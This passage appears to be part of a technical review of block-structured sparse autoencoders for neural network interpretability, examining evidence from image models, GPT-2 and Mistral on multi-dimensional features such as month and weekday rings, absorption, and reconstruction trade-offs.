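Without known factors in real activations, Fel and colleagues compared designs by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to within a set error. Reconstruction was unsuitable because it improved with every increase in the number of blocks, the number open or the width. Description length has four parts: which blocks are open, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary, which is sent once for all tokens. A coordinate with variance v takes about ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) bits, where δ is the permitted error. If its variance is 15 times the permitted error, it takes 2 bits, and if its variance is far below the permitted error, it takes almost none.

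They set the permitted error at 20% of the variance, because DINOv3's activations still supported image classification and segmentation almost perfectly when rounded that coarsely. Depth estimation needed an error of 10% or less.

Blocks save bits on the first part. Naming 16 open blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If the blocks had width 3 and each column were a separate latent, naming 48 active latents out of 12,288 would take about 449 bits.

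Across 96 configurations of the Grassmannian design, the description was shortest at block widths of 2 to 4, and shorter than at width 1 for every dictionary size and number of open blocks. However, these comparisons hold the number of blocks fixed as the width grows, so an ordinary dictionary with 4,096 latents, 16 of them active, is compared with one that has 4,096 blocks, 16 of them open. Identifying the active latents or open blocks takes the same description length in both, so the advantage must come from a reduction in the remaining error that saves more than the extra coordinates add. A harder test for blocks of width 4 would be a comparison with an ordinary dictionary of 16,384 latents, 64 of them active, which Fel and colleagues do not report.

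The result also depends on the design. For the vanilla version, the best width varied from 1 to 3 across settings, so in some of them ordinary signed latents did as well as any block. The minima were shallow, and the researchers trust the general trend more than any particular width.

### How many dimensions a block uses

A block of width 16 may use fewer than 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest axis. For example, a block with variances of 3, 3, 1 and 1 along four axes has a stable rank of 8/3 ≈ 2.7. In DINOv3 the average settled near 3 even at width 16. They conclude that the model's visual concepts are mostly two- to four-dimensional, and suggest that the low dimensionality reflects the three-dimensional scenes in the images.

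Stable rank, however, gives little weight to weaker axes. They also computed an entropy-based measure, which counts those axes more fully. For the vanilla and Grassmannian designs, it was 60% to 66% of the width, or about 10 dimensions out of 16. Only the Group Lasso design was low on this measure too, at just under 3. A three-dimensional block may not hold a three-dimensional concept. In their artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks that held up to three unrelated lines.

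For each ImageNet category, Fel and colleagues looked for the block that best identified it. Blocks did better than single latents at every sparsity, but they fitted a direction inside each block to the category labels, which can't be done with a single latent. Maps of where blocks fired across an image were also smoother than those for single latents, by a factor of about five at width 4 with 64 blocks open.

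### Curves in InceptionV1

Curve angles in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, are roughly a visual counterpart to the weekday circle. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and an ordinary autoencoder had found features for angles the neurons missed. Each of these neurons and features covers only part of the full turn. Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian block of width 16 that was active at every angle.

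As a curve turns through an angle θ, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. The researchers decomposed it into harmonics:

m(θ) = Σ_n (a_n cos nθ + b_n sin nθ)

Each harmonic has its own two vectors, a_n and b_n, and circles n times in their plane during one full turn of the curve. The first harmonic carries 59% of the variance and gives the curve's direction. The second carries 18% and repeats every 180 degrees, so it gives the orientation without distinguishing a curve from its reverse. This would explain why some curve neurons respond at two opposite angles. The third carries 12% and repeats every 120 degrees.

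Any loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the team checked that these harmonics were not noise. They kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then carried only 0.04% each.

The curve block also shows that stable rank can understate the number of dimensions a block needs. The curve's three harmonics fill six dimensions. If each harmonic splits its variance evenly between two axes, the strongest axis carries 29.5% of the total variance, and the stable rank is only about 3.4. In that case, a block of width 3 would have left out half of the second harmonic and all of the third.

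To test whether blocks affect a model's output, the researchers set the coordinates of a "pretzel" block in the image generator SDXL to different values that had occurred naturally. The model drew pretzels with different twists and braids. Moving the coordinates of other blocks along their curved shapes changed the style of a hat or the milk pattern on a cup of coffee. The researchers chose these examples for display and did not measure how the method compares with steering with ordinary latents.

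### From images to text

The artificial test isn't specific to images, so signed codes and a shared gate should also help with language model activations if those are sums of points in small subspaces. The tests on DINOv3 and InceptionV1 can't show whether text has this structure. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong assumption for language, much as single directions are for curved shapes. Their model treats each activation as a separate draw of a few factors, and they expect data with temporal or hierarchical structure to need other designs.

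The first attempts on a language model came within weeks and were informal. In July 2026, the Hugging Face user asher577 (2026) trained the vanilla design on layer 24 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and released the result as *bsf_070926*. It has 4,096 blocks of width 64, with 16 open per token. It explained 86.5% of the variance, but only 362 blocks were in use, and about eight that were nearly always open carried half the energy. Those eight can span 512 dimensions, so much of the reconstruction came from a large fixed subspace rather than a sparse choice of features.

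A second dictionary, *bsf_071226* (2026), halves the number of blocks and adds a learned bonus to the norms of blocks that rarely open. This kept 1,927 of 2,048 blocks in use. The dictionary explained 84.8% of the variance, against 80.3% for an ordinary autoencoder with 80 active latents. But its 16 open blocks of width 64 can use up to 1,024 coordinates, nearly 13 times as many as the ordinary autoencoder and a quarter of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether blocks suit text. In an automated test of whether written descriptions predict when blocks open, the average score was 0.81 over blocks but 0.67 when weighted by use, so the most-used blocks tended to be harder to describe.

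*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) provides better evidence. It applies the vanilla design to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Some blocks activated on both images and text. One represented different kinds of containers, with related words in separate regions. Another represented fruit and vegetables, and most of its text tokens had been split across three ordinary latents. At width 16, the average stable rank was about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

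The researchers then edited features on the noun in an instruction to "pick up" one object to make the robot pick up a different one. In 60 trials, the robot put the substituted object in the basket 93.3% of the time with block edits and 75.0% with ordinary latents. The edits used an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 latents, but each block had three coordinates, so the block edits could change nearly three times as many numbers. On image tokens, ordinary latents did better, reproducing 97.3% of the intended change in new scenes, compared with 84.6% for vanilla blocks. The noun experiment is the most direct evidence so far that a block trained partly on text can encode a distinction that affects what a model does, though the text consisted of short robot instructions and the distinction was between objects, not positions on a circle.

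## Days, months and numbers: do they appear as single latents?

In Mistral 7B, months mostly do appear as a single latent. Dalili and Mahdavi found a block whose coordinates hold all twelve months in calendar order. In Engels's 2024 experiments on GPT-2, the month circle was spread over many latents, even when he trained the latents in groups. There is less evidence for weekdays and almost none for numbers.

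The answer depends on what it means for a family such as the weekdays to appear as a single latent. Four different things could be true:

- **Coverage:** one block opens for every member of the family.
- **Order:** the block's coordinates put the members in their real arrangement, with Wednesday between Tuesday and Thursday.
- **Concentration:** few other blocks carry information about the family.
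- **Use:** changing what the block contributes changes the model's answers to match.

A block can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a block of width 6 could activate for all seven days of the week and distinguish them without representing their order, because seven points in six dimensions can all be equally far from one another.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) on the same layers of the two models where Engels and colleagues had found circles. Both versions have 4,096 blocks. The GPT-2 version uses blocks of width 6 and activates 20 per token, while the Mistral version uses blocks of width 8 and activates about 10.

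### Twelve months in Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi counted a block as responding to months if it opened on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. Eight blocks met these conditions, compared with 77 latents in the Mistral autoencoder that Engels and colleagues published.

They then identified which block or latent contributed most in the direction of each point on the ring of month activations. Two blocks were the top contributors around the whole ring, compared with 12 latents. The two blocks accounted for 67% of the total norm of the eight blocks, while the 12 latents accounted for 28% of the total activation of the 77 latents.

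These counts favour blocks partly because a block is bigger than a latent. Eight blocks of width 8 have 64 decoder columns, compared with 77 for the single latents, and the two leading blocks have 16, compared with 12 for the leading latents. The months take up about as many directions as they do with single latents, but with far fewer gates. Some of the difference in shares also follows from the counts alone, because if all were equally active, two of the eight blocks would have 25% of the total and 12 of the 77 latents would have 16%.

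The two dictionaries also differ in other ways, any of which could change how many latents respond to months. The published one has twice as many columns and uses about 285 latents per token, while SASA allows 80 coordinates. Engels and colleagues trained the published dictionary on twice as many tokens, with a penalty on the square roots of the latent values.

The evidence that the months are in order is better. When Dalili and Mahdavi averaged the dominant block's coordinates for each month, the twelve averages formed a complete ring in calendar order. Twelve points can be arranged around a ring in almost 20 million orders, so this one is very unlikely to arise by chance. It would be weak evidence, though, if the projection had been fitted to the calendar, as it was in a GPT-2 plot described below. The averages also don't show how widely individual tokens scatter.

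### Why one block should be enough

In theory, the months should occupy one block rather than two. SASA's training loss penalizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix D_k E_k, which maps an activation to block k's contribution. E_k is block k's part of the encoder. The norm grows with the number of directions the block passes on and with how strongly it passes them.

Suppose the only feature is a unit circle, only one block may open at a time, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. If one block handles the whole circle, the best solution passes both directions of the plane at 90% strength. The reconstruction error is then 0.01 and the penalty 0.18, for a total loss of 0.19. If two blocks divide the circle instead, each taking two opposite quarters, the points in each block's quarters still vary in both directions. Each block therefore needs both directions, the penalty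 applies to all four, and the total loss rises to about 0.33.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general result for a feature that evenly fills a sphere of radius t in d dimensions. If only one block may be active and the penalty weight is below t²/d, every optimal solution assigns almost all points to the same block, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace.

The proof doesn't cover the situation in a language model, where several features are added together and several blocks are open. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that artificial features often split across two blocks in that situation, though they used a different design. The theorem is about one feature spreading over several blocks, so it also doesn't cover several features sharing one block.

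### Block 1473 in GPT-2

In GPT-2, days, months, years and seasons share a single block, block 1473. In the first version of the paper, Dalili and Mahdavi reported that a random time word had a larger norm in this block than a random other token about 94% of the time. The five strongest examples they list from web text are all weekday names.

In a plot of the block's coordinates, the four categories occupied distinct regions. The block therefore records which kind of time word is present, but it isn't a weekday latent or a month latent. It may not even count as one feature under Engels and colleagues' definition. A token names a day or a month but not both, so if some rotation of the coordinates puts days and months on separate axes, the block holds a mixture of features that never occur together.

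The training loss does not discourage a block from holding more than one feature. A block that holds two perpendicular planes has the same nuclear norm as two blocks with one plane each, and in both cases only one block is active on any one token. A block of width 6 has room for two or three small features.

The first version of the paper presented the block as replacing 35 ordinary latents: 9 for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. But when Dalili and Mahdavi used an ordinary autoencoder to isolate the temporal part of GPT-2's activations, they needed ten principal components to explain 90% of its variance. The block's six columns can't explain that much, so other blocks must carry some of the temporal information.

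The paper also shows the months in a circle inside block 1473, but this is weak evidence that the block represents their order. Dalili and Mahdavi averaged the coordinates for each month, then fitted a linear map that sends the twelve averages as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With six coordinates and only twelve points, this fit would explain about 6/11 (55%) of the target circle's variance even if the averages were random, and it would do equally well with the months in alphabetical order. The seasons in the plot are averages of their months, so their correct order is not additional evidence. Fitting the same map with the months in shuffled orders would show how much of the circle comes from the block.

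In Mistral, days and months seem to be represented separately. Different blocks best detect weekday names and month names, and intervening on either block mostly affects the family of names it detects best. The difference could come from the model, the wider blocks or the smaller number of open blocks.

Other blocks group related families too. Block 1570 in Mistral responds to cities, countries and continents, and block 1711 in GPT-2 responds to sports, championships and awards. In a plot of 3,552 cities and their countries, cities and countries occupied distinct regions of block 1570. But every prompt had the form "City: … Country: … Continent: …", so the separation might partly reflect the word before each name.

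### Reading the member from the block

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the coordinates of a block that activates for any weekday reveal which weekday it is. They ran this test in GPT-2 on ten families: weekdays, months, seasons, numbers, colours, directions, languages, animals, countries and US cities. For each family, they chose the block that best detected it and trained a linear classifier to predict the member from the block's six coordinates. For ordinary dictionaries, the classifier could use up to six latents, also chosen for how well they detected the family.

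The classifier was 86.2% accurate with one block and 68.9% accurate with the latents of the best ordinary dictionary. With up to four blocks or 24 latents, accuracy rose to 94.8% and 86.7%, so allowing more columns roughly halved the gap.

The rule for selecting latents puts ordinary dictionaries at a disadvantage. A latent qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples, and a latent for Monday fires on about a seventh of weekday examples. A dictionary with a perfect latent for each day would identify every weekday correctly, but none of those latents would qualify, so weekdays would be left out of that dictionary's average.

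Few latents seem to have qualified in some cases. In a smaller dictionary with 30 active latents, the TopK autoencoder's accuracy was 51.6% with a limit of either six or 24 latents, probably because no more than six qualified. The test therefore shows that a block that detects a family also tends to encode the member, while a latent that detects a family often doesn't, but ordinary dictionaries may still preserve the member's identity.

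The advantage also depends on how many coordinates can be active. In dictionaries with 12,288 columns, blocks led by 12 points when 120 coordinates could be active (78.2% versus 66.1%), but by only 2 points when 240 could be (68.0% versus 65.8%).

High accuracy does not show that a latent captures order, because the seven equidistant points described earlier would also allow perfect prediction. Dalili and Mahdavi also report only averages over the families, so a high score on countries could hide a low one on months.

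### How much of the family lies in other blocks

To measure concentration, Dalili and Mahdavi adapted the absorption test, previously used for first letters, to the same ten families. They trained a linear probe to find the direction in GPT-2's activations that best indicates a family, and chose the main blocks or latents that represent that family. When these supplied less than the full component of an activation along that direction, they measured how much came from other blocks or latents. If the component for "Tuesday" is 10 and the main block supplies 6, up to 4 may come from other blocks.

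In the main comparison, with 24,576 columns and 120 active coordinates, mean absorption was 23.9% for blocks and 46.4% for the best ordinary dictionary. Cases in which the main blocks or latents were completely inactive while another one activated in their place were also rarer with blocks, at 10.9% against 25.0%.

The gap shrinks as more coordinates become active. With 60 active coordinates, absorption was 5.5% for blocks and 32.0% for the best ordinary dictionary. With 240, it was 45.7% and 54.3%. In a dictionary twice as wide with 240 active coordinates, it was 58.1% and 58.6%, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs.

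One possible reason is the number of gates. At a fixed number of coordinates, a dictionary of wide blocks opens fewer blocks than an ordinary dictionary opens latents, so there are fewer other places for the family to go. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained blocks of different widths in dictionaries of 12,288 columns, and their results can be rearranged by the number of blocks or latents open at once:

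| Open at once | Absorption, blocks | Absorption, three ordinary designs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.2% (width 2), 36.0% (width 4), 50.5% (width 8) | 26.5% to 46.8% |
| 60 | 51.4% (width 2), 57.4% (width 4) | 43.4% to 48.1% |
| 120 | 78.9% (width 2) | 49.7% to 52.2% |

With the same number of gates open, blocks have no advantage over single latents, and with 60 or 120 open they do worse. But with 5 or 10 blocks of width 6 open, absorption was below 8%. Blocks seem to reduce family absorption mainly because they can supply the same number of coordinates through fewer gates. Matching the number of open gates gives blocks more coordinates than the latents, so the comparison isn't fair in other respects, but it fits Jerpelea and Ananthram's finding that opening too many blocks makes features split.

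Dalili and Mahdavi also checked whether blocks point in similar directions. For each pair among the 500 most active blocks of one GPT-2 dictionary, they measured the largest cosine between a direction in one block and a direction in the other. The median was 0.131, about what unrelated subspaces of this size would give. Only 0.16% of pairs, or about 200, had a cosine above 0.5. A family could still be split across blocks with low overlap, because the split blocks in Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiments usually held perpendicular parts of the same shape.

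### Removing and adding a block's subspace

To test whether Mistral uses these blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the block that best distinguished month names from other tokens, and did the same for weekdays. This procedure does not guarantee that the month block is the one with the ring. They then gave Mistral prompts that repeat a sentence and stop before the name, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They measured the total probability Mistral gave to all month names or all weekday names as the next word.

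One experiment removed the part of the activation at the first "Monday" that lay in the block's eight-dimensional subspace. The other replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a vector to the noun's activation. This vector was the block's average contribution at the month or weekday names in four of the sentences, and the experiment tested it on twelve others.

| Intervention at layer 8 | Any month name | Any weekday name |
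|---|---|---|
| Name present, no change | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Block's subspace removed | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Noun in place of the name, no change | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Block's vector added | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Block's vector added at double strength | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Next-best block's vector added at double strength | 7.2% | 11.3% |

The effects are large and specific to the chosen blocks. Removing a random vector of the same length as the part removed also changed almost nothing. The added vectors worked even in sentences that called for a different kind of word. For example, in sentences written for weekdays, such as "The meeting is on", the month vector raised the probability of a month name from 0.6% to 56.8%.

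The name is also stored outside the block, however. If the prompts with nouns show roughly how the model behaves without a name to repeat, removing the subspace had a little over half the effect of removing the name. The rest may come from other directions at layer 8, or from information that earlier layers had already copied to later tokens.

Dalili and Mahdavi also compare the blocks only with other blocks and random directions. They do not report the same interventions with ordinary latents, so the results don't show that blocks steer better than ordinary latents.

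Most importantly, these experiments test only for the category, not for each member's position on the ring. If removing the block made Mistral answer "Thursday" instead of "Monday", the total probability of weekday names would not change. The added vector is an average over the whole family, which largely cancels out the differences between members. If the block held only an evenly spaced ring centred on zero, this average would be zero and adding it would do nothing. Adding it works very well, so the block also holds something that all the months share, similar to the intensity direction that Engels and colleagues found alongside their circles.

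### Moving a block's point round the ring

Dalili and Mahdavi report that in Mistral, shifting the activation at a day or month token around the corresponding ring changed the probabilities of the day or month names. This supports the earlier evidence that the rings matter to the model. But they describe moving the activation itself, on a ring found by applying principal component analysis to the activations, so the experiment doesn't involve a block's coordinates.

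A test of the block would need to exchange one member for another. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues give a definition that states the requirement exactly. Let x and x′ be the activations for two prompts, P the projection onto a subspace, M the rest of the model, and h the rule that reads off its answer. The subspace is a representation space for the task if, for every pair of prompts,

h(M((I − P)x + P x′)) = h(M(x′)).

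Replacing only the part of the activation inside the subspace must make the model give the other prompt's answer. For a block, P would be the projection onto its decoder columns. For example, the answer to "Four months from January is" is May. Replacing the month block's part of the activation with the corresponding part from "Four months from March is" should change the model's answer to July.

Engels and colleagues have already run 1,584 such replacements for months and 294 for weekdays, using circles fitted to the activations. For weekdays in Mistral, they also used the plane they had found by clustering latents at layer 8, the layer SASA was trained on. Repeating the experiment with a SASA block would show directly whether the block captures the position as well as the clustered plane does. Dalili and Mahdavi's paper doesn't report this experiment. The nearest result for blocks is the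 robot study, where exchanging an object in a block's coordinates usually changed which object the robot picked up, but objects have no natural order.

The result would matter even if the days form seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found in Llama. Replacing Monday with Thursday requires only that the block put the two in different places. Testing order would require more, such as using the same rotation to move every day one place along the ring and checking that each answer moves forward by one day.

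### Numbers, ages and years

Numbers were one of the ten families in the GPT-2 tests, so they contributed to the averages for member prediction and absorption, but Dalili and Mahdavi give no separate scores for them. Each family had only 4 to 16 members, too few to show whether a block represents a long scale.

There is slightly more evidence for years. Block 1473 responds to them and separates them from days, months and seasons. But the paper doesn't report whether 1997 lies next to 1998 in the block's coordinates, or whether any block contains the ring of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2.

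Dalili and Mahdavi found a curve corresponding to age in Mistral's activations. Moving an activation along this curve made the model favour "senior" over "child". As with the rings, they moved the activation itself rather than a block's coordinates.

Bhalla and colleagues found similar curves for ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, and a curved surface for colours, with hue running round it and lightness along it. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's outputs changed smoothly on tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code. These shapes would be good targets for blocks because an activation's position on them affects what the model writes, but Bhalla and colleagues tested only ordinary autoencoders on them.

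The shapes found so far for numbers are less certain targets. Engels and colleagues mention earlier work that found a U-shaped curve for the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2, but only for one kind of prompt, and the curve had no effect on the model's answers. They also cite work that found directions shared by numbers with the same last digit. If numbers were arranged around a circle by last digit and along a third coordinate by size, they would form a helix, which would fit easily into a block of width 6 or 8.

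Dalili and Mahdavi tested a helix only in the synthetic experiment, where individual TopK latents responded only to short stretches of a circle or helix. They also trained SASA on these two shapes and a sphere, placed in 64 dimensions with a little noise, using blocks of width 4 with one block active at a time. A single block responded to the whole of each shape and used only as many dimensions as the shape needed, two for the circle and three for the helix and sphere. The paper doesn't report a comparable test for numbers in a language model, where a block would have to separate the helix from everything else the token represents.

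## What a fixed budget buys: reconstruction, absorption and description

Putting a family such as the months behind one gate can make reconstruction less accurate. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi compared their block autoencoder, SASA, with three ordinary designs: TopK, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens at once. With the same number of active coordinates, SASA reconstructed the activations less accurately than all three at every budget they tried. How much this counts against blocks depends on what a fair comparison should hold fixed.

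### Equal coordinates, unequal freedom

Two dictionaries can match in the number of decoder columns, the number of coordinates they may use on a token, the number of latents or blocks active at once, or the number of bits needed to write out their codes. With blocks wider than 1, matching some of these means giving up others. Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison matches columns and coordinates:

| | Ordinary dictionary | SASA |
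|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Active coordinates | 120 | 120 |
| Active units | 120 latents | 20 blocks |
| Bits needed to name the active units | about 1,089 | about 179 |

The last row counts possible selections. There are about 2^1,089 ways to choose 120 latents out of 24,576, but only about 2^179 ways to choose 20 blocks out of 4,096. Block coordinates can be negative, unlike an ordinary latent's value, but 120 signs add at most 120 bits, which makes up for only a little of the difference.

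For this reason, Fel and colleagues consider comparisons at a fixed budget confounded. Blocks start at a disadvantage when both methods use the same number of active coordinates. Ignoring signs, an ordinary dictionary with the same columns could copy any block code exactly by activating all six columns of each active block, but blocks can't copy most ordinary codes, because 120 freely chosen latents will almost never form 20 complete sets of six.

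Matching the number of active units reverses this. Any 20 columns lie in at most 20 blocks, so 20 active blocks can reproduce 20 active latents and still have up to 100 coordinates left over. Fel and colleagues matched active units in their comparisons on DINOv3, and even so, the reconstruction gain from wider blocks shrank as dictionaries grew. They suggest that a larger dictionary can already cover a feature with several small blocks.

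Matching only the selection bits would unfairly disadvantage ordinary dictionaries. With 179 bits, an ordinary dictionary could select only 15 of its 24,576 latents, and it would store 15 coefficients while the block code stored 120 coordinates.

### Reconstruction on GPT-2

With 24,576 columns and 120 active coordinates, SASA had a CE score of 98.7%, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for the ordinary designs. A sweep with 12,288 columns shows a gap at other budgets too:

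| Active coordinates | SASA | Ordinary designs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.8% | 98.7% to 98.8% |
| 60 | 97.3% | 99.2% to 99.3% |
| 120 | 98.5% | 99.5% to 99.6% |
| 240 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

These scores look close together because they are measured against a model whose residual stream is set to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that this damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, yet when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

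The shortfall from 100% is more informative, and SASA's is 3.5 to 4 times that of the best ordinary design at every budget in the sweep. If zeroing the activations raised the model's average log loss by 10, a score of 98.7% would mean that the model typically gave the correct next token about 12% less probability than it did with the original activations, while a score of 99.6% would mean about 4% less.

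Across rows of the table, 30 ordinary latents reconstruct slightly better than 120 SASA coordinates, and 60 do about as well as 240. Blocks of width 6 therefore need roughly four times as many coordinates as there are ordinary latents to reach the same reconstruction score.

The 20 active blocks have four times as many coordinates as the 30 single latents, but they don't need four times as many bits. Naming 30 latents out of 12,288 takes about 300 bits, while naming 20 blocks out of 2,048 takes about 159. The block code saves 141 bits on the selection but has to record 90 more coordinates. If every coordinate takes the same number of bits, the block code is shorter only when that number is below about 1.6. By the formula Fel and colleagues used for DINOv3, a coordinate takes 1.6 bits when its variance is about eight times the permitted error. Some coordinates in a wide block may vary much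 less than that, so either code could be shorter in a full count of bits.

### Narrower blocks lose less

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the block width. With 12,288 columns and 120 active coordinates, the results were:

| Block width | Active units | Bits needed to name them | CE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary designs) | 120 of 12,288 | 969 | 99.5% to 99.6% |
| 2 | 60 of 6,144 | 483 | 99.0% |
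| 4 | 30 of 3,072 | 240 | 98.8% |
| 6 | 20 of 2,048 | 159 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 15 of 1,536 | 118 | 98.4% |

Width 2 scored best of any block width at all four budgets. This fits the selection argument, because with a fixed number of coordinates, wider blocks leave fewer units to choose.

Limited selection can't be the whole explanation, though. The same results look different when arranged by the number of units active at once:

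| Active units | Ordinary designs | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.7% to 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| 60 | 99.2% to 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | – |
| 120 | 99.5% to 99.6% | 99.6% | – | – |

Thirty blocks of width 2 have 60 coordinates in total, yet they scored lower than 30 single latents. With ideal codes, the blocks could do at least as well, because if the ordinary dictionary's columns were grouped into pairs, activating at most 30 pairs could reproduce anything its 30 active latents produce. The loss must therefore come from the way SASA computes its codes or from its training.

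The encoder is a likely cause, because an open block passes on all its coordinates, including any that respond only to overlap with unrelated features, whereas an ordinary latent that isn't selected contributes nothing. The nuclear-norm penalty may also reduce accuracy, because it shrinks each block's output. In a synthetic test with 128 features, Dalili and Mahdavi found that adding the penalty lowered explained variance from 98.3% to 97.2%.

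The data matter as well. In the synthetic experiment with 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi compared TopK and SASA at equal coordinates, without the penalty. Each could use 64 coordinates per input, which gave SASA four blocks of width 16. The table shows how much of each feature's variance they explained:

| Dimensions of the feature | TopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.8% |
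| 4 | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| 12 | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 95.6% |

SASA did worse than TopK on single directions and better on all wider features. The pattern was less regular with 32 coordinates and blocks of width 8, when the widest features no longer fitted into one block. In that setting, SASA explained more of the variance of 16-dimensional features than TopK did (83.0% against 47.1%), but less of the variance of 12-dimensional features (84.1% against 94.3%).

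If GPT-2's activations were mostly sums of features with four or more dimensions, SASA should have had a similar advantage in the GPT-2 sweep. Its deficit suggests that this layer mostly represents features with fewer dimensions. This is compatible with the weekday and month circles, which have little effect on an average over all text because few tokens name a day or a month.

The GPT-2 runs also differed in two ways unrelated to blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi normalised SASA's inputs and raised its learning rate gradually at the start of training (warm-up). The ordinary autoencoders were trained without either.

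Normalisation changes how much each activation counts in training. Suppose one activation has length 10, another has length 100, and an autoencoder misses each by a tenth of its length. The squared errors are 1 and 100, so the longer activation counts a hundred times as much. After rescaling to a common length, both count equally. The CE score averages over tokens regardless of activation length, which is closer to SASA's training objective. The difference in normalisation therefore probably doesn't explain SASA's lower scores and may even make the gap look smaller than it is. Its effect on absorption is harder to predict.

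### Why earlier comparisons looked better for blocks

Earlier comparisons often used ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty as the baseline. The group penalties tried in 2024, for example, improved on a ReLU autoencoder but did not similarly improve gated or TopK designs. Gao and colleagues had found that TopK reconstructs better than ReLU with the same number of active latents, and that the gap grows with dictionary size.

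Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison with published autoencoders has this weakness, since both published models are of the ReLU type:

| | GPT-2, published | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral 7B, published | Mistral 7B, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | 24,576 | 12,288 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Active coordinates | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
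| CE score | 98.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Explained variance | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |

SASA's reconstruction is worse than the baseline's on GPT-2 but better on Mistral. The Mistral result is the best evidence that blocks improve reconstruction, because SASA led with a smaller dictionary, less training and fewer active coordinates. But the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. In the GPT-2 sweep, a TopK dictionary with 12,288 columns and 60 active latents scored 99.2%, well above the published ReLU autoencoder with twice as many columns. Measured against TopK, SASA's deficit on GPT-2 grows from about one point to about two. Training a TopK dictionary on the same Mistral activations would show whether SASA's lead there comes from the blocks.

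The first version of the paper presented these results as evidence that SASA needs fewer training examples. That would save substantial time, because running Mistral to collect activations for a million tokens took about 197 seconds, while the autoencoder's forward and backward passes took about 8.

The theory behind the claim is less persuasive for small features. Dalili and Mahdavi prove an upper bound on the number of activations needed to find a feature's subspace. For a circle in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with a permitted error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 530,000. For an ordinary dictionary, they calculate how many activations it takes for every direction to receive at least one. This is only about 92 for the 16 lines that cover a circle at 10% error. The first figure is a loose upper bound and the second is a bare minimum, so either method could actually need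 fewer activations. If the unknown constant in their covering bound is about 1, the formulas give a lower number for blocks only from about seven dimensions upwards, and only when ordinary dictionaries are limited to one direction at a time.

### First-letter absorption

Korznikov and colleagues showed on synthetic data that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful latents, so a lower CE score is not enough to reject a design. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary that activates one latent per input, which reconstructs everything perfectly but reveals no structure. A loss in reconstruction might be worth accepting if blocks represent features more consistently.

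The usual test of consistency is absorption on first letters. For each letter, the benchmark picks up to ten main latents and then measures absorption much as the test on word families did. Full absorption again counts only the cases in which the main latents are all silent. The table compares SASA with whichever ordinary design had the lowest absorption in each setting:

| Columns | Active coordinates | Mean, SASA | Mean, best ordinary | Full, SASA | Full, best ordinary |
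|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 60 | 15.9% | 11.0% | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| 12,288 | 120 | 15.1% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| 12,288 | 240 | 14.8% | 15.4% | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| 24,576 | 60 | 10.7% | 9.1% | 16.3% | 14.8% |
| 24,576 | 120 | 11.3% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| 24,576 | 240 | 21.5% | 23.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| 49,152 | 60 | 15.6% | 10.6% | 17.3% | 17.9% |
| 49,152 | 120 | 16.6% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
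| 49,152 | 240 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% | 16.0% |

An ordinary design had the lowest mean absorption in five of the nine settings, including every setting with 60 active coordinates. SASA's largest lead was with 24,576 columns and 120 active coordinates, the setting of the main comparison. That lead was partly due to an unusually high result for TopK, whose absorption was 21.7% there but 13.8% with half as many columns and 13.2% with twice as many. Block width had no consistent effect. Reducing it from 6 to 2 lowered mean absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% with 30 active coordinates, but raised it from 14.8% to 17.8% with 240.

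SASA does much better on full absorption, with the lowest figure in eight of the nine settings. Part of this advantage arises because the benchmark scores single coordinates and counts a main latent as silent only if its value is below 10⁻⁸. The coordinates of an open block are almost never that close to zero. If another coordinate in the same block represents the letter, the main coordinate will still have some small value, and the benchmark won't count the case as full absorption.

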